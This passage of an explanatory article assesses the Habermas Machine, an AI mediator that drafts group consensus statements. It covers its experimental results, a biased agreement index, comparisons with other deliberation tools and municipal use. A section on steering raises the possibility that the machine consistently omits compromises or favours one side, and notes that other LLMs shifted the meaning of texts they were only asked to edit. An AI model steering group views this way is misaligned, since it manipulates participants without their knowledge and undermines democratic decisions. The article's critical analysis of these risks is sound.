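The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105, and participants tended to prefer longer statements. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer, more informative and better at expressing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

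The 56–44 result is a modest win for the machine over ordinary participants, who were doing an unfamiliar job for an hour or so. It is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators, who can also ask questions and notice when someone is upset. The human mediators had no round of critiques, but this did not favour the machine because the comparison covered only first statements.

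In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so just because they had put more work into it. To check, the researchers gave 50 other groups revisions from a machine that had seen their critiques and revisions from a machine that had not. The groups preferred the revisions that used their critiques.

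Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so distrust of AI did not prevent them from endorsing the results. But they were mostly volunteers from an online research platform, and no real decision depended on the statements. People might be more suspicious of an algorithm that drafted their town's housing policy.

### Who moved towards whom?

Tessler and colleagues also asked whether groups became less divided. Their index of group agreement is the share of members on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 percentage points, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

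People's positions converged after they used the machine, but not when they exchanged opinions directly, without a mediator. One likely reason is that people who see only each other's opinions learn where they disagree but have no shared position to move towards. A group statement gives them one, and they have some influence over it because they can criticise it. Tessler and colleagues also mention that in free discussion some people are heard more than others, some exaggerate their views to gain influence, and group loyalties can make beliefs more entrenched. Writing privately to a mediator should reduce all three problems.

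The groups that used the machine had a statement, a vote and a round of critiques, each of which could have contributed to their convergence. The comparison with direct exchange therefore does not show that the AI's wording was essential. A skilled human who followed the same steps might achieve similar convergence, but more slowly.

The index also has a built-in bias. In a group split 3–2, it rises from 20 to 60 if one member moves from the smaller side to the larger, but stays at 20 if one member moves the other way, because the split is still 3–2. When everyone takes a side, the index can rise only if more people join whichever side ends up larger. It also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their opinions, so it doesn't change when two opponents move closer together, from "strongly" to "somewhat".

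Support for the majority's position increased, so some of the convergence may be conformity by people who found they were outnumbered. But the revised statements also addressed the minority's criticisms, and someone in the minority who sees an objection answered has a better reason to change position than someone who sees only the result of a vote. The experiment doesn't show how many people changed for each reason.

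### Could the machine steer the group?

The researchers repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of British residents. Participants' views again converged. On controversial issues, separate groups also tended to move in the same direction.

That pattern may have arisen because the groups found the same arguments persuasive, or because the machine's statements favoured one side in every group. Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the statements and concluded that it did not explain the shifts. But other LLMs have shifted the meaning of texts on guns and atheism when asked only to edit them, so anyone who builds a similar machine on a different model would need to test it for bias.

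The votes provide some protection, because a statement that openly favoured one side would do badly in a divided group. But they can't rule out subtler influence. Many different statements might win a group's approval, and the members see only those the machine offers, so nobody would know if it consistently left out a compromise the group would have liked.

Developers can limit this kind of influence by restricting what the AI contributes. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI that helps people reflect on a policy before they discuss it in mixed groups of three. When someone asks it for facts, it is instructed to suggest that they search for themselves. This makes it less useful as a source of information but gives it fewer opportunities to affect which facts people hear.

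### Agreement without contact

Members of a Habermas Machine group write to the software rather than to one another. This protects quiet people from confident ones, but it also removes most of the contact that might reduce hostility. Someone can endorse a common statement about the voting age and still think that the people on the other side are fools. None of the study's four research questions was about feelings towards opponents, and the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiment provides little evidence about affective polarisation.

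According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, technology might be able to optimise the search for consensus, but this is not deliberation, which requires empathy, trust and a willingness to confront conflict. The objection is persuasive if the aim is to repair relations between citizens, but weaker if a council only needs to know which version of a plan most people could accept. Empathy between participants helps with that task but isn't essential.

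A single design can pursue both aims. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, proposes "Dynamic Deliberation", in which people discuss an issue in rounds and vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds. Participants still talk to one another, and the statements keep them from repeating the same arguments. A test could compare this design with the Habermas Machine's private procedure and include a feeling thermometer.

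### Use in public decisions

Some of these tools are already used outside experiments. In July 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the MIT Governance Lab announced that Washington, D.C. would be the first American city to use deliberation.io. The Stanford team has also worked with partners in Ghana, and discussions in the two countries have covered subjects such as AI in education and government reform. Deliberation.io combines Socratic dialogue with other tools, including ones that display participants' preferences and summarise policy ideas, so the experimental results for Socratic dialogue may not apply when a city uses all of them together.

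*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* examines what would have to happen before governments could rely on the Habermas Machine, including how to scale it up and how to judge whether it is fair to every participant. Tessler and colleagues name two conditions, that participants represent the population and that they contribute in good faith. Good faith will be difficult to guarantee once a decision depends on the outcome. An organised group could submit dozens of exaggerated opinions to try to shift the statement towards its view, and LLMs make such opinions very easy to write.
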